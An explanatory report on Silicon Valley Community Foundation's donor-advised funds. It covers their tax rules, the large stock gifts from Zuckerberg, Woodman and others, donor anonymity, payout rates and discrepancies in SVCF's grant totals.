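# Silicon Valley Community Foundation's donor-advised funds and the giving of tech fortunes

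## What the foundation is and how a donor-advised fund works

Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) is a public charity in Mountain View, California. A community foundation pools gifts from many donors, traditionally to benefit one place. SVCF's home area is San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, south of San Francisco, where Apple, Google and Facebook are based. Created in 2007, it has become the largest community foundation in the United States, mainly by holding charitable accounts for people who made fortunes in technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Test of Leadership* (2020) lists among its clients Facebook's co-founder Mark Zuckerberg, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Reed Hastings of Netflix and the two founders of WhatsApp.

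Most of these accounts are donor-advised funds (DAFs). A donor gives money to a charity, takes a tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which other charities should receive the money. The charity that holds the account, called the sponsor, owns the money from the first day.

### The life of an account

An account at Silicon Valley Community Foundation begins with a gift of at least $5,000, according to the foundation's *A Guide to Donor Advised Funds*. The gift can be cash, listed shares, shares in a private company, cryptocurrency or real estate, and the donor cannot take it back. The donor deducts it from that year's taxable income and can carry any amount above the annual limit forward for five more years. A donor who gives shares that have risen in value can usually also avoid capital gains tax on them, which is much of the appeal for company founders.

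SVCF then invests the money. The donor chooses among five investment pools, which range from one holding money market securities and certificates of deposit to a long-term growth pool with 55% in shares. The donor may change the mix once a year. A donor with $1 million or more in the account may instead recommend a private investment adviser to manage the money.

When the donor is ready to give, whether next week or in ten years, they recommend a charity through an online portal or by email. Staff check the charity's eligibility, usually within a few days, and send the money with a letter that names the fund unless the donor prefers anonymity. If SVCF rejects a recommendation, it promises to explain why and suggest alternatives. After the donor dies, a successor, often a child, can take over as adviser.

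The staff check concerns eligibility. Nothing in the process that SVCF describes to donors tests whether a grant is a good idea.

### The legal definition and the forbidden grants

Congress wrote DAFs into the tax code through the Pension Protection Act of 2006 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4966, in the U.S. Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023) subchapter, sets three conditions. The account must be separately identified by reference to the contributions of one or more donors. A sponsoring organization must own and control it. The donor, or someone the donor appoints, must have or reasonably expect to have "advisory privileges" over its grants or investments. An account can therefore count as a DAF even if the sponsor has promised nothing in writing, as long as the donor has good reason to think the sponsor will listen.

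The tax code imposes penalty taxes on improper grants from DAFs. A DAF may not pay any individual. It may not pay an organization for a purpose that is not charitable, and it may pay an organization that is not a public charity only if the sponsor takes "expenditure responsibility", which means tracking the money and obtaining reports on its use. Grants to most public charities, to the sponsor itself and to other DAFs are exempt from these rules. A sponsor that makes a forbidden grant owes 20% of the amount, and a manager who knowingly agreed to it owes 5%, up to $10,000. Under section 4967, if a grant brings the donor or a relative more than an incidental benefit, the tax is 125% of that benefit. The Treasury proposed detailed rules under section 4966 in 2023, but had not made them final when the Council on Foundations reviewed them in *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds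 under Section 4966*.

A wealthy donor has two main alternatives to a donor-advised fund. A private foundation is a charity that one donor or family usually funds and controls. A philanthropic LLC is an ordinary company that its owner uses for giving, investing and political spending.

| | Donor-advised fund | Private foundation | Philanthropic LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | At once; up to 60% of adjusted gross income for cash, 30% for listed shares | At once; up to 30% for cash, 20% for listed shares | None for putting money in; the owner may deduct later gifts to charities |
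| Control | Sponsor owns the money, donor advises | Donor or family, through the board | Owner |
| Payout duty | None in federal law | About 5% of assets a year | None |
| Disclosure | Sponsor lists grants by recipient, without the account behind each | Foundation lists its grants publicly | No duty to publish grants |
| Political spending | No support for candidates; some lobbying through the sponsor | No support for candidates; penalty tax on most lobbying | Lobbying and campaign spending both lawful |

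A DAF donor gives up legal control of the gift in exchange for the largest deduction. How much control the donor loses in practice depends on how often the sponsor rejects the donor's grant recommendations.

### Who decides in practice

By all accounts, sponsors seldom refuse a donor's recommendation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Posts Donor-Advised-Fund Data to Quell Criticism* (2016) reports that the sponsor has the last word in law but usually follows the donor's wishes. The reporter Marc Gunther, who profiled SVCF for Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2017, called the sponsor's control a "legal fiction". When he asked Emmett Carson, SVCF's founding chief executive, how much influence he had over the accounts, Carson compared it to that of parents, who have a lot of control before their children can talk and "less and less" afterwards. Neither publication gives a count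 of refusals, so the claim rests on what people in the field concede, though it is telling that the head of the largest community foundation did not dispute it.

SVCF does use its legal power as sponsor in one case. If a donor makes no grants for two years, SVCF moves the money into its own community fund, Carson's successor Nicole Taylor told the Associated Press (2024). The rule does not affect a donor who gives every year, even to causes that SVCF would never have picked.

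Carson defended deferring to donors as a matter of principle. He told Gunther that giving is "intensely personal" and that his own belief in the importance of housing did not make hospitals or the arts unimportant. Many of his donors came from elsewhere and wanted to help there. He asked whether they should have ignored Ebola until it reached San Mateo County. The plan for SVCF, which predated him, had committed it to supporting donors' own definitions of community, "locally, nationally, and around the globe".

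He also had a commercial reason. The charitable arms of the investment firms Fidelity and Schwab also sponsor DAFs. When Gunther wrote, they charged 0.6% a year against SVCF's 1% on accounts up to $3 million, and all three charged lower rates on larger accounts. Schwab Charitable's *Administrative Fees for Core Accounts and Professionally Managed Accounts* (2021) still listed the 0.6% rate, with a minimum of $100. Schwab Charitable is now called DAFgiving360, and its donors granted nearly $10 billion in 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *DAFgiving360 Donors Grant Nearly $10 Billion to Charities*. Because the tax code exempts grants from one DAF to another, an unhappy donor can recommend a transfer to a rival. In 2016 SVCF sent $25 million to a DAF at Goldman Sachs, and over 2015 and 2016 it sent another $21 million to Fidelity, Schwab and similar sponsors. SVCF could lawfully refuse such a transfer,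 but it would then have trouble attracting the next gift, and it depends on very few donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that ten donors supplied 75% of its $1.9 billion in contributions in 2018.

The argument against deferring to donors starts with the purpose of a community foundation. Sterling Speirn, who ran one of SVCF's two predecessors, asked Gunther whether the lives of "the poor kids in East San Jose" should not be better for having tech titans as neighbors. Other community foundations consider it their job to put local needs in front of donors. The public also has an interest, since taxpayers bear part of the cost of each deduction, and Jan Masaoka of the California Association of Nonprofits has complained of a mismatch between that cost and what the public gets back.

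Carson faced a more awkward complaint from his own clients. Three wealthy donors told Gunther that they had chosen SVCF to support the community, had asked staff for local ideas, and were disappointed with the advice. Three anonymous donors are thin evidence, but Carol Larson, then president of the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, also thought that a good share of donors would welcome more guidance. Gunther judged SVCF's research on charities less rigorous than that of GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do. Respecting a donor's choice of cause doesn't excuse weak research, and a sponsor that charges more than Schwab needs to offer something for the higher fee.

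### From merger to Nicole Taylor

SVCF formed when the Peninsula Community Foundation, in San Mateo County, merged with the Community Foundation of Silicon Valley, in Santa Clara County. Both were designed to focus on their local areas. Carson came from the Minneapolis Foundation to run the merged foundation. He courted technology companies as well as individuals, partly because advising a young company on its giving was a way to meet founders before they became rich.

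Contributions to SVCF grew unevenly, falling from $292 million in 2007 to $155.6 million in 2010 before reaching $1.4 billion in 2013, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Transformed Fund Reaps Windfall* (2014). Two donors gave 71% of the 2013 total, most of it in one gift of Facebook shares from Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan. The board's chairman said that SVCF was "not the Mark Zuckerberg foundation". Assets later peaked above $13 billion.

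In April 2018 former employees accused a senior staff member of sexual harassment. Carson (2018), in *Silicon Valley Community Foundation Statement on Allegations of Workplace Misconduct*, announced that SVCF had hired a law firm to investigate. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the firm reported misconduct by senior executives, including racial and sexual comments, berating and bullying. Carson stepped down in late June. The Chronicle attributed his departure and that of his chief fundraiser, Mari Ellen Loijens, to the scandal. Greg Avis, a former board chair, filled in for eight months and found local charities "really angry" at how SVCF had treated them.

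Taylor, who had earlier led the East Bay Community Foundation, took over in December 2018. She said her aim was to put "the 'community' back into community foundation". She was still chief executive in December 2025.

### What SVCF itself controls

Taylor had little discretionary money to do it with. In 2016, near the height of Carson's expansion, SVCF held $8.2 billion, but its endowment, the permanent fund it spends at its own discretion, was only $216 million, or less than 3% of the total. The San Francisco Foundation held $1.3 billion, including an endowment of $800 million. SVCF made $1.3 billion in grants that year but chose the recipients of only $19.2 million. Donors and companies directed the rest. By 2018, SVCF's discretionary grants had fallen to $14.8 million.

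Small sums can still have an effect. In 2009 SVCF commissioned a report on the harm that payday loans do. It then gave about $3.4 million to groups that opposed the loans and urged local governments to act. By 2017, 14 local jurisdictions had restricted the lenders. Gunther thought such work laudable but not bold. And $19 million a year is too little to noticeably lower the price of housing.

SVCF is much larger in its latest accounts, with total assets of $12.3 billion in 2024, up 18.8% in a year, according to Grantable's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*, which draws on tax filings. Impala's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation* reproduces figures from Form 990, the annual public return of a US charity. They show that SVCF received $3.08 billion in contributions in 2024 and made $3.33 billion in grants, down from $5.08 billion in grants the year before. SVCF spent about $75 million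 on everything other than grants in 2024, or roughly 0.6% of its assets, but this total does not show the fee rate on any particular account.

*Nicole Taylor*, a TIME profile (Booth, 2025), gives SVCF's grant total for 2024 as $1.5 billion, less than half of the Form 990 figure. A $1.309 billion grant to the Further Future Foundation in Berkeley, listed in Kindora's *About Silicon Valley Community Foundation*, may partly explain the gap. If that grant was made in 2024 and SVCF left it out of its own count, it would account for most of the difference.

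### How much reaches the two counties

SVCF made $1.52 billion in grants over the past year, of which 8.6% went to local needs in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties and 79% left the Bay Area, according to San José Spotlight's *Silicon Valley’s wealthiest skip their own backyard* (2025). The local share had been under 10% in each of five years, with a low of 3.9% in 2023–24. The outlet discloses that it has received money from SVCF's journalism fund. Alex Shoor called many of the valley's companies "very short-sighted". His San José group, Catalyze SV, had just scaled back its housing advocacy after local foundations withdrew funding.

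Taylor said she was not satisfied either. Her explanation was that the valley is full of transplants, who give to the country, state or city they came from, and that national and global crises draw her donors' attention. She added that local grants in the first three quarters of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024.

San José Spotlight reports $131 million in local grants for 2025 and $182.2 million for the year before, which conflicts with Taylor's remark. But $131 million is 8.6% of $1.52 billion, and TIME gives $1.5 billion as the figure for 2024. The $182.2 million is about 4% of the $4.6 billion that SVCF's donors gave in 2023. The two sums are therefore probably for 2024 and 2023, which would fit Taylor's remark. If so, the local share doubled while local charities received 28% less. The share depends mostly on how much a few very large donors give elsewhere, and the same $131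 million would be about 4% of the $3.33 billion on the Form 990.

The share of SVCF's giving that stays in the wider Bay Area has fallen from 55% in 2013 to 21%. The amount given there rose unevenly, from roughly $208 million to $319 million before inflation. InfluenceWatch, a partisan watchdog site, notes that SVCF's Bay Area giving fell 46% in 2017 while its assets grew 64%. Taylor's point about transplants helps explain why so much money leaves, but the valley was full of transplants in 2013 too. The growth of a handful of accounts with national or scientific aims seems a better explanation of the change.

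Taylor will not try to force donors, because compulsion "takes the joy out of giving". She relies on events, giving guides and meetings with local charities. Early in the pandemic, she also urged donors to donate up to 5% of their account balances to the local response. SVCF's COVID-19 funds raised $63 million in 2020, about 0.7% of the assets the foundation held at the end of 2019.

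## Gifts of appreciated stock and the Facebook donations of 2012 and 2013

The largest gifts to SVCF have mostly been company shares, not cash. A donor who gives shares that have risen in value avoids capital gains tax on the increase and deducts the shares' full market value from taxable income. As a charity, SVCF can then sell the shares tax-free.

To deduct the shares' full market value, the donor must have owned them for more than a year. IRS Publication 526, *Charitable Contributions* (2025), gives the example of a donor who can deduct only $800 for stock bought at that price and donated five months later, when it is worth $1,000.

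### A worked example

Suppose a founder has held listed shares for several years. They cost almost nothing and are now worth $100 million. The top federal rate on long-term gains is 23.8%, made up of a 20% capital gains tax and a 3.8% tax on investment income. The founder has enough salary or similar income, taxable at the top rate of 37%, to use the whole charitable deduction. From 2026, each dollar deducted saves such a taxpayer at most 35 cents. The table shows the result in millions of dollars, before state tax.

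| | Give the shares | Sell, pay tax, give the rest | Sell and keep the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gains tax | 0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Charity receives | 100 | 76.2 | 0 |
| Income tax saved by the deduction | 35 | 26.7 | 0 |
| Founder ends with | 35 | 26.7 | 76.2 |

Compared with selling first, giving the shares leaves the charity better off by $23.8 million and the founder by $8.3 million. The $100 million gift still costs the founder $41.2 million compared with keeping the money.

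The value of the deduction depends heavily on the kind of income it offsets. Many founders have small salaries and live on long-term gains, which are taxed at the 20% rate. The same deduction would save such a founder only about $19 million, so the gift would cost about $57 million. State tax, however, increases the advantage of giving stock rather than selling it first. California taxes gains like wages, at up to 13.3%, so a Californian who sold first would have only $62.9 million left to give.

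### Ceilings, floors and caps

The annual limits on deductions for gifts of listed shares, 30% of income for a public charity and 20% for a private foundation, matter most to founders whose incomes are small relative to their shareholdings. Unused deductions can be carried forward for five years, so a founder who earns $50 million a year and gives $100 million in shares to SVCF can deduct $15 million a year for six years, or $90 million in total. The remaining $10 million of the deduction expires. If the shares went to a private foundation, the founder could deduct only $60 million.

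The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in 2025, added two limits that apply from 2026. Donors can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, and people in the 37% bracket save at most 35 cents in tax per dollar deducted. For a founder with $400 million of income taxable at the top rate, the floor removes $2 million from a $100 million deduction. The remaining $98 million saves $34.3 million in tax, against $37 million under the 2025 rules. The change is fairly small, but *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), a critical report from the Institute for Policy Studies, found that wealthy donors put record amounts into DAFs before the new rules took effect.

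### Listed and unlisted shares

The IRS lets a donor deduct the market value of long-held listed stock given to either a DAF or a private foundation. For listed shares, then, this deduction is usually not an advantage of DAFs, though people often describe it as one. The main exception is that a family can't deduct the market value of gifts to a private foundation beyond 10% of the company's total stock.

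Donors of unlisted shares can generally deduct the shares' market value if they give to a public charity, but only their cost basis if they give to an ordinary private foundation. If the founder in the example gave $100 million in shares before the company went public, he or she could deduct $100 million by giving through a DAF and close to zero by giving through a foundation. Neither gift would trigger capital gains tax. The tax advantage of a DAF over a foundation is therefore greatest before a company goes public, and afterwards it shrinks to the difference between the 30% and 20% ceilings.

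Giving shares before a company goes public has drawbacks. The donor needs an appraisal, and the appraised value may be far below what the shares will sell for after the offering. Founders also tend to have little income to offset before they can sell stock, though they can carry unused deductions forward for five years, which helps if the company goes public soon.

The best-known gifts to SVCF were all publicly traded shares. The donors could also have deducted the shares' market value if they had given them to a private foundation, so other features of a DAF, such as privacy and the lack of a payout rule, probably mattered more in their decision to use one.

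### The two Facebook gifts

Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan announced their first large gift to SVCF on December 18, 2012, seven months after Facebook went public. They gave 18 million Facebook shares, worth about $499 million at that day's closing price of $27.71 (Helft, 2012, *Mark Zuckerberg donates $500 million*). Zuckerberg wrote that the gift would "lay the foundation for new projects" and that the couple would look next at education and health. SVCF had already helped oversee his 2010 pledge of $100 million to public schools in Newark, New Jersey.

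A year later the couple gave another 18 million shares. The share price had roughly doubled, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy valued the second gift at $992.2 million. This time they stated no purpose. According to *Zuckerberg Commits $1-Billion More to Silicon Valley Community Fund* (Bermudez, Daniels and Wallace, 2013), Carson declined to say how SVCF would use the money. He also declined to say what kind of account would hold it. McCambridge (2013) quotes him listing the options, which included a gift to SVCF's own operating fund, a DAF and a "quasi-foundation" with its own board. Later press accounts describe Zuckerberg's money at SVCF as a DAF.

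Facebook disclosed the second gift alongside a large share sale. The company sold 27 million new shares, and Zuckerberg sold 41.35 million of his own for about $2.3 billion, according to *Facebook's Zuckerberg makes $1 billion donation to local nonprofit* (Bailey, 2013). He also exercised an option to buy 60 million shares at a price fixed years earlier. Facebook (2013) expected most of his sale proceeds to go toward the resulting tax bill. Afterward, he still owned about 444 million shares, worth more than $24 billion, and his voting power fell only from 65.2% to 62.8%.

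The gifts mattered far more to SVCF than to Zuckerberg's control of Facebook. Silicon Valley Community Foundation's *Return of Exempt Organization* (2015), its Form 990 for 2013, reports $1.29 billion in contributions, somewhat less than the Chronicle's count. The second gift made up 77% of that total, and about 90% of the year's contributions came as stock. The first gift was about 53% of the $946 million that SVCF received in 2012.

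### What is known about the couple's taxes

Zuckerberg and Chan's tax returns are private. The public record includes the number of shares they gave, the market price, the option and the sale, but not the cost basis of the donated shares or the deductions the couple claimed.

Tax rates at the time give an upper limit on the federal tax savings from the second gift. If the donated shares had cost almost nothing and the couple would otherwise have sold them, they avoided about $236 million in capital gains tax. If they used the entire deduction against income taxed at the 2013 top rate of 39.6%, they saved up to another $393 million.

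They may well have had enough income to use the whole deduction in one year. When an executive exercises an option of this size, the difference between the market price and the option price generally counts as ordinary income. Bailey thought the option price was likely much lower than the market price. If it was close to zero, 60 million shares at the offering price of $55.05 (Facebook 2013) would have produced about $3.3 billion in income. The deduction limit, 30% of that income, would have been $991 million, almost exactly the value of the gift.

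The close match suggests that someone sized the gift to fit the ceiling, but this is an inference from arithmetic. The couple had given the same number of shares a year earlier, when the price was half as high, so they may have just repeated the first gift. Zuckerberg could also have had other income that raised the ceiling.

### GoPro and the timing argument

The deduction for donated stock depends on the share price on the day of the gift, and critics accuse founders of donating when the price peaks. The first Facebook gift doesn't fit that criticism, because the shares doubled over the next year and the couple could have deducted twice as much by waiting.

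Nicholas Woodman's gift fits the criticism much better. His company GoPro, which makes wearable cameras, went public in June 2014 at $24 a share. Fox Business' *GoPro Slides as CEO Donates 5.8M Shares to Charity* reported that a lock-up barred its early backers from selling until December. By the end of September the price had roughly quadrupled. According to GoPro (2014), Woodman and his wife, Jill, then gave 5,821,739 shares to SVCF, and the bank J.P. Morgan agreed to release them from the lock-up on October 3. The couple called their account the Jill + Nicholas Woodman Foundation, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *GoPro Founders Give $500-Million to Silicon Valley Community Foundation* (2014) explained that it was a DAF. They did not say what causes it would support.

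Investors took the gift as a bad sign. GoPro shares closed nearly 7% lower on October 2, reducing the company's market value by about $800 million, according to Reuters' *GoPro shares slump after early IPO lockup break*. The donated shares were worth about $500 million when the couple announced the gift and about $435 million by mid-October, according to *One Hint and Many Questions About How GoPro's Founders Will Give Away* (2014).

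GoPro's stock fell to near $18 at the end of 2015 and below $6 by 2018, according to a 2018 New York Times investigation republished by Pulse as *How tech billionaires hack their taxes with a philanthropic loophole*. At $18, the donated shares would have been worth about $105 million, but Woodman's deduction was still based on their price in the fall of 2014. He also sold a large block of his own shares later that year, which gave him a large income for the deduction to offset.

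When Woodman gave SVCF the shares, they were worth about half a billion dollars, and SVCF was free to sell them from October 3. Roger Colinvaux, a tax professor at the Catholic University of America, therefore went too far when he told the Times that Woodman "potentially gets a very large deduction and gives nothing away." Charities lost money because SVCF kept the stock until "later in 2015", as Woodman said in an online question session. Neither he nor SVCF has said what the stock sold for.

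The annual ceiling also makes it unlikely that Woodman got the full benefit. To use a $500 million deduction, he would have needed about $1.67 billion of income over six years. His fortune was about $3 billion on paper in 2014, and much of that was in GoPro stock.

Still, the critics have found a flaw in the rules, which fix the donor's deduction on the day of the gift while charities bear any later loss. Charities also get any later gain, as they did with the first Facebook gift. Congress could instead limit the deduction to what the sponsor receives when it sells the shares. It already sets a similar limit for donated cars. A donor who claims more than $500 for a car can usually deduct no more than the charity's sale price. A rule like this for stock would give both donor and sponsor a reason to want a quick sale.

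Other founders gave after a windfall without such a collapse. WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum gave SVCF $556 million in Facebook stock in 2014, after Facebook bought WhatsApp. He and his co-founder Brian Acton gave a total of $846 million, according to Pulse. Reed Hastings gave $1.1 billion in Netflix shares in 2024, equal to more than a third of SVCF's contributions that year. Netflix had been listed for over two decades by then, so his gift was unrelated to the sudden tax bill that a flotation can bring.

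### Does SVCF sell the shares?

After the GoPro gift, SVCF had to file a *Form 3* (2014) with the Securities and Exchange Commission to report that it owned the company's stock. It is harder to establish whether SVCF usually sells or keeps donated shares.

The 2013 tax return suggests that SVCF kept much of the first Facebook gift for at least a year. SVCF's net assets grew by about $613 million more than its income and spending can explain, and most of the difference was probably unrealized gains on investments. The value of 18 million Facebook shares rose by about $490 million between the two gifts. But the whole stock market did well in 2013. SVCF's gross receipts also imply that it sold at least $1.3 billion of assets that year, which may have included some of the Facebook shares.

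More recent evidence suggests that SVCF sells donated stock. Its quarterly SEC report of US-listed holdings for June 30, 2025, as reproduced by the data site Fintool, lists about $1.8 billion, with 97% in a single fund that tracks the S&P 500. The report lists no shares in GoPro, Netflix or Facebook's parent, Meta. By then, SVCF had therefore sold the Netflix shares from Hastings, passed them on, or placed them with an outside manager who reports separately.

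SVCF's stake in the payments company Block may be an exception. It owned 292,868 shares, worth $19.9 million, and neither bought nor sold any during the quarter, according to Equibles, another data site. Fintool estimates that the shares had an average cost of about $218 each, compared with a price of $68 at the end of June. Block's co-founder Jack Dorsey has had a DAF at SVCF, so these may be donated shares that SVCF kept as they lost more than two-thirds of their value.

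These reports cover only about a seventh of SVCF's assets. They leave out private companies and cryptocurrency, and may leave out accounts that donors' own advisers manage. SVCF held the GoPro shares for months, so it did not have a policy of always selling at once, but the evidence is too limited to show how often it keeps a donor's stock.

### How much the public pays

Collins and colleagues estimate that taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of every dollar the ultra-wealthy donate. The two federal tax benefits in the worked example total about 59 cents per dollar, so the 73-cent estimate must also include savings on other taxes, such as state income tax or the estate tax that heirs would have faced.

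Both figures assume that the founder would otherwise have sold the shares, but many founders never sell. If they hold their stock until death, the cost basis resets to the market value, and their heirs owe no capital gains tax on the earlier increase. For a founder who would have done that, a gift of shares avoids no capital gains tax, and the income tax benefit is at most 35 cents per dollar. Estate tax then matters more, since a gift to charity also takes the shares out of the estate.

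Defenders of DAFs reply that the donor can never get the shares back. "People have irrevocably given money away to charity," Karey Dye, who ran Goldman Sachs's DAF program, told the Times. The tax rules support this, since the IRS allows the deduction only if the donor has a written acknowledgment that the sponsor has "exclusive legal control" over the gift. The arithmetic also supports it, since even the founder who gets the largest federal benefit in the example ends up $41 million poorer than one who sells and keeps the money.

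This is a good answer to the claim that donors profit from these gifts, but a weaker one to Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, who objects that donors get the maximum tax benefit at the start but "don't have to do anything with it." The public pays its share of the cost in the years when the donor claims the deduction, however long the money takes to reach a working charity.

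## Anonymity and the timing of grants

Outsiders usually can't find out how long a particular donor's money takes to reach a working charity. SVCF's Form 990 doesn't show which account paid for each grant, and no federal law sets a deadline for an account to pay anything out.

### What each party can see

When a donor recommends a grant to a hospital, the donor and SVCF's staff can see the whole transaction. If the donor has asked for anonymity, the hospital may know only that the money came from SVCF. The public sees the hospital's name and an amount on SVCF's Form 990, with a purpose as vague as "General Nonprofit Support". If three SVCF donors gave to the hospital that year, the form doesn't show who gave what.

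Donors can choose how private each grant is. Silicon Valley Community Foundation tells them they can name their fund and still make some grants anonymously, or "keep everything anonymous".

A private foundation must list its grants and main contributors on its public annual return, so anyone can connect the family behind it to the recipients. But the foundation can hide the final recipient by giving to a DAF, whose sponsor then makes the grant in its own name.

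In 2016 SVCF tried to answer complaints about secrecy by publishing a searchable catalog of its 2015 grants. The catalog covered $479.7 million of the $823 million SVCF gave that year. It left out employee matching programs and SVCF's supporting organizations, which work much like private foundations. Al Cantor, a consultant and critic of DAFs, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the catalog still didn't show which funds had made which grants, or how many funds were "essentially inactive". Carson replied that there was "no smoking gun" and that critics needed to "put up or shut up", though they could hardly prove their case without the account-level records Cantor wanted.

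### Privacy and influence

Donors have ordinary reasons to want privacy. A known donor attracts requests for money, some religious traditions prize anonymous giving, and people who fund contested causes may fear harassment or lawsuits. The fear of lawsuits has some basis. In the Associated Press's *Where tech, politics & giving meet*, Taylor described "real" and "palpable" anxiety about legal attacks on racial justice work, and said SVCF had helped launch a legal education and defense fund. She was talking about nonprofits, but their donors could reasonably worry too.

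The objection is that privacy also hides influence. Kindora lists First Look Media Works, a journalism nonprofit, among SVCF's grantees. Readers who want to know who funds its journalism will not find the donor's name in SVCF's return. The same is true of any think tank or advocacy group that receives money from a DAF.

DAF donors seem to favor "politically engaged" charities. Brian Mittendorf of Ohio State University and Helen Flannery of the Institute for Policy Studies found that these charities receive nearly 6% of DAF payments, compared with 3.6% of money from other sources. TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context* quotes their results. This broad category includes any charity that lobbies or has a related organization active in campaigns. Anonymity may not explain the difference, because people who open DAFs may be more political than other donors.

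Flannery also found that sponsors that receive more money from private foundations give significantly more to political organizations. She suggests that some foundations may be using DAFs to avoid disclosure. That is plausible, but a correlation across sponsors can't show that any foundation's money went to a political group. Only records for individual accounts could show that, and sponsors don't have to publish them.

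### Reasons to wait

New tech donors often have good reasons to delay. Inside Philanthropy's *Explosion* describes people who are too busy with their jobs to create a foundation or don't want to build one while their plans are still changing. A founder whose company has just gone public may want the tax deduction this year but not yet know which charities to support.

Money already held in DAFs can also keep grants steady in a year when contributions fall. Contributions to DAFs fell 21.7% in 2023, to $59.43 billion, according to *The 2024 DAF Report* (2024) by National Philanthropic Trust, a large national DAF sponsor. Grants fell only about 1%, from $55.5 billion to $54.8 billion, according to ABC News' *Donor-advised fund assets top $250 billion*.

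Neither argument justifies waiting forever, which the law also allows. SVCF offers endowed funds that support a donor's chosen causes in perpetuity. Raskas (2026), in *Philanthropy's $328 billion blind spot*, points out that an individual's DAF often has no board or staff who know what the donor wanted. If the donor never told anyone, whoever inherits the advisory privileges has to guess.

### How an average can hide an idle account

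The payout rate is the usual measure of how quickly DAFs give. It is the grants made in a year divided by the assets held at the start of that year. Suppose a sponsor has two funds that each start the year with $100 million, and one grants $50 million while the other grants nothing. The sponsor's payout rate is 25%, five times what the law requires of a private foundation, even though half of its assets were in a fund that made no grants. If that fund earned 7% a year and still made no grants, it would hold about $197 million after a decade.

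The national payout rate is also about 25%. The Donor Advised Fund Research Collaborative, a group that studies these accounts, published its figures for 2024 in December 2025:

| | 2024 | Change from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 3.56 million | +18.4% |
| Assets | $326.45 billion | +27.5% |
| Contributions | $89.64 billion | +37.3% |
| Grants | $64.89 billion | +19.0% |
| Payout rate | 25.3% | +1.3 percentage points |

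Raskas quotes slightly different totals from the same group, $328 billion in assets and $64.6 billion in grants, perhaps because it revised them.

The payout rate depends heavily on the formula. Dividing the 2024 grants by assets at the end of the year, after a strong stock market, gives just under 20%. When National Philanthropic Trust tried four formulas on the 2022 data, the results ranged from 19% to 34%, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Giving Is Down Except for DAFs Says New Report* (2023). Even the lowest of these is well above the 5.1% median payout in 2024 that Collins and colleagues report for private foundations with more than $1 billion. But each of those foundations must meet a legal minimum, while a sponsor's average can include DAFs that grant nothing.

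The Chronicle cites a study of Michigan community foundations in which more than half of the DAFs granted less than 5% of their assets a year. Some of these may be endowed funds, which spend slowly on purpose. The figure is based on the number of accounts rather than dollars, so most of the money may have been in the more active ones.

Taylor told the Associated Press that SVCF's largest funds are "the most active of all of our donors" and give out hundreds of millions of dollars every year. SVCF's totals are so large that some of its biggest accounts must be very active, but the totals don't show whether all of them are.

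SVCF's rule on inactive funds takes effect after two years without a grant, which is fairly strict. Community foundations usually allow two to five years, according to the Council on Foundations' *Creating an Inactive Funds Policy*. But SVCF's rule applies only to donors who have not recommended "any grants" (Silicon Valley Community Foundation, 2024). It sets no minimum amount, so a donor with $100 million could apparently satisfy it with one small grant every two years.

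### SVCF's grants since 2012

SVCF made $285 million in grants in 2012, the year of the first Facebook gift. Inside Philanthropy puts the total at $476 million in 2014, $823 million in 2015 and $1.3 billion in 2016. The 2016 total was the first to match the $1.29 billion that SVCF had received in 2013.

The recent figures are harder to interpret because SVCF's announced totals are lower than those in its tax returns. The table combines the announced totals with expenses and assets from Grantable. Nearly all of the expenses are grants.

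| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants announced by SVCF | $2.6 billion | $4.58 billion | about $1.5 billion |
| Total expenses on Form 990 | $4.24 billion | $5.16 billion | $3.40 billion |
| Assets at end of year | $10.98 billion | $10.36 billion | $12.30 billion |

SVCF reported that its grants rose 76% in 2023. Its total expenses rose only 22%, so grants did peak that year, but probably less sharply than the announcement suggested. Taylor attributed the increase to some large donors who "really doubled down big" on things they cared about.

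Three grants seem to account for much of it. Kindora lists $1.309 billion to the Further Future Foundation in Berkeley, $586 million to the CZ Institute for Advanced Biological Imaging and $576 million to CZ Biohub SF. The list has no dates, but it also includes grants of $108,221,844 to Evidence Action and $47.5 million to an education group. Cause IQ's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF)* lists the same two amounts from the 2023 return, so the three large grants are probably from 2023 too. Together they come to $2.47 billion, about half of that year's total.

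They would also explain why 2023 was an exception to the shift of SVCF's money away from the Bay Area. SVCF counted $3.1 billion in grants to organizations in the region that year, 68% of its total. The three recipients would have received about four-fifths of the $3.1 billion. Only $186 million went to SVCF's two home counties.

If SVCF's donors made no grants the size of these three in 2024, that would explain most of that year's drop in the announced total and all of the drop in the tax return total. But the Further Future grant dates from 2023, so it can't explain why SVCF's two totals for 2024 differ by about $1.8 billion.

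A better explanation may be that SVCF leaves transfers to DAFs at other institutions out of its announced totals, as it said it did for 2023. It may also have left out other kinds of giving, as it did in the 2016 catalog. Using the announced total instead of the grants on its Form 990 lowers SVCF's payout rate from 32%, which is above the national average, to about 15%. Both rates are measured against all of SVCF's assets at the start of 2024.

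### Where the Facebook money went

The two recipients with "CZ" in their names belong to the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub network, a group of biomedical research institutes that Zuckerberg and Chan founded. SVCF does not comment on individual donors, but the money very likely came from the couple.

The two grants total $1.16 billion, while the stock gifts of 2012 and 2013 were worth about $1.49 billion when the couple made them. Some of the Facebook money may have gone into biomedical research after a decade of growth, but the couple could also have added to their account later or spent the original gifts on something else first. Because SVCF doesn't report each account's balance or grants, outsiders can't match a particular gift to a particular grant.

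If the grants came from the early gifts, the money took about ten years to reach institutes that the donors had set up.

The two Biohub grants can be traced to their donors only because the recipients' names include the donors' initials. The Further Future grant was larger than those two combined, and SVCF's return does not identify its donor. Kindora lists the grant's purpose only as "sciences".

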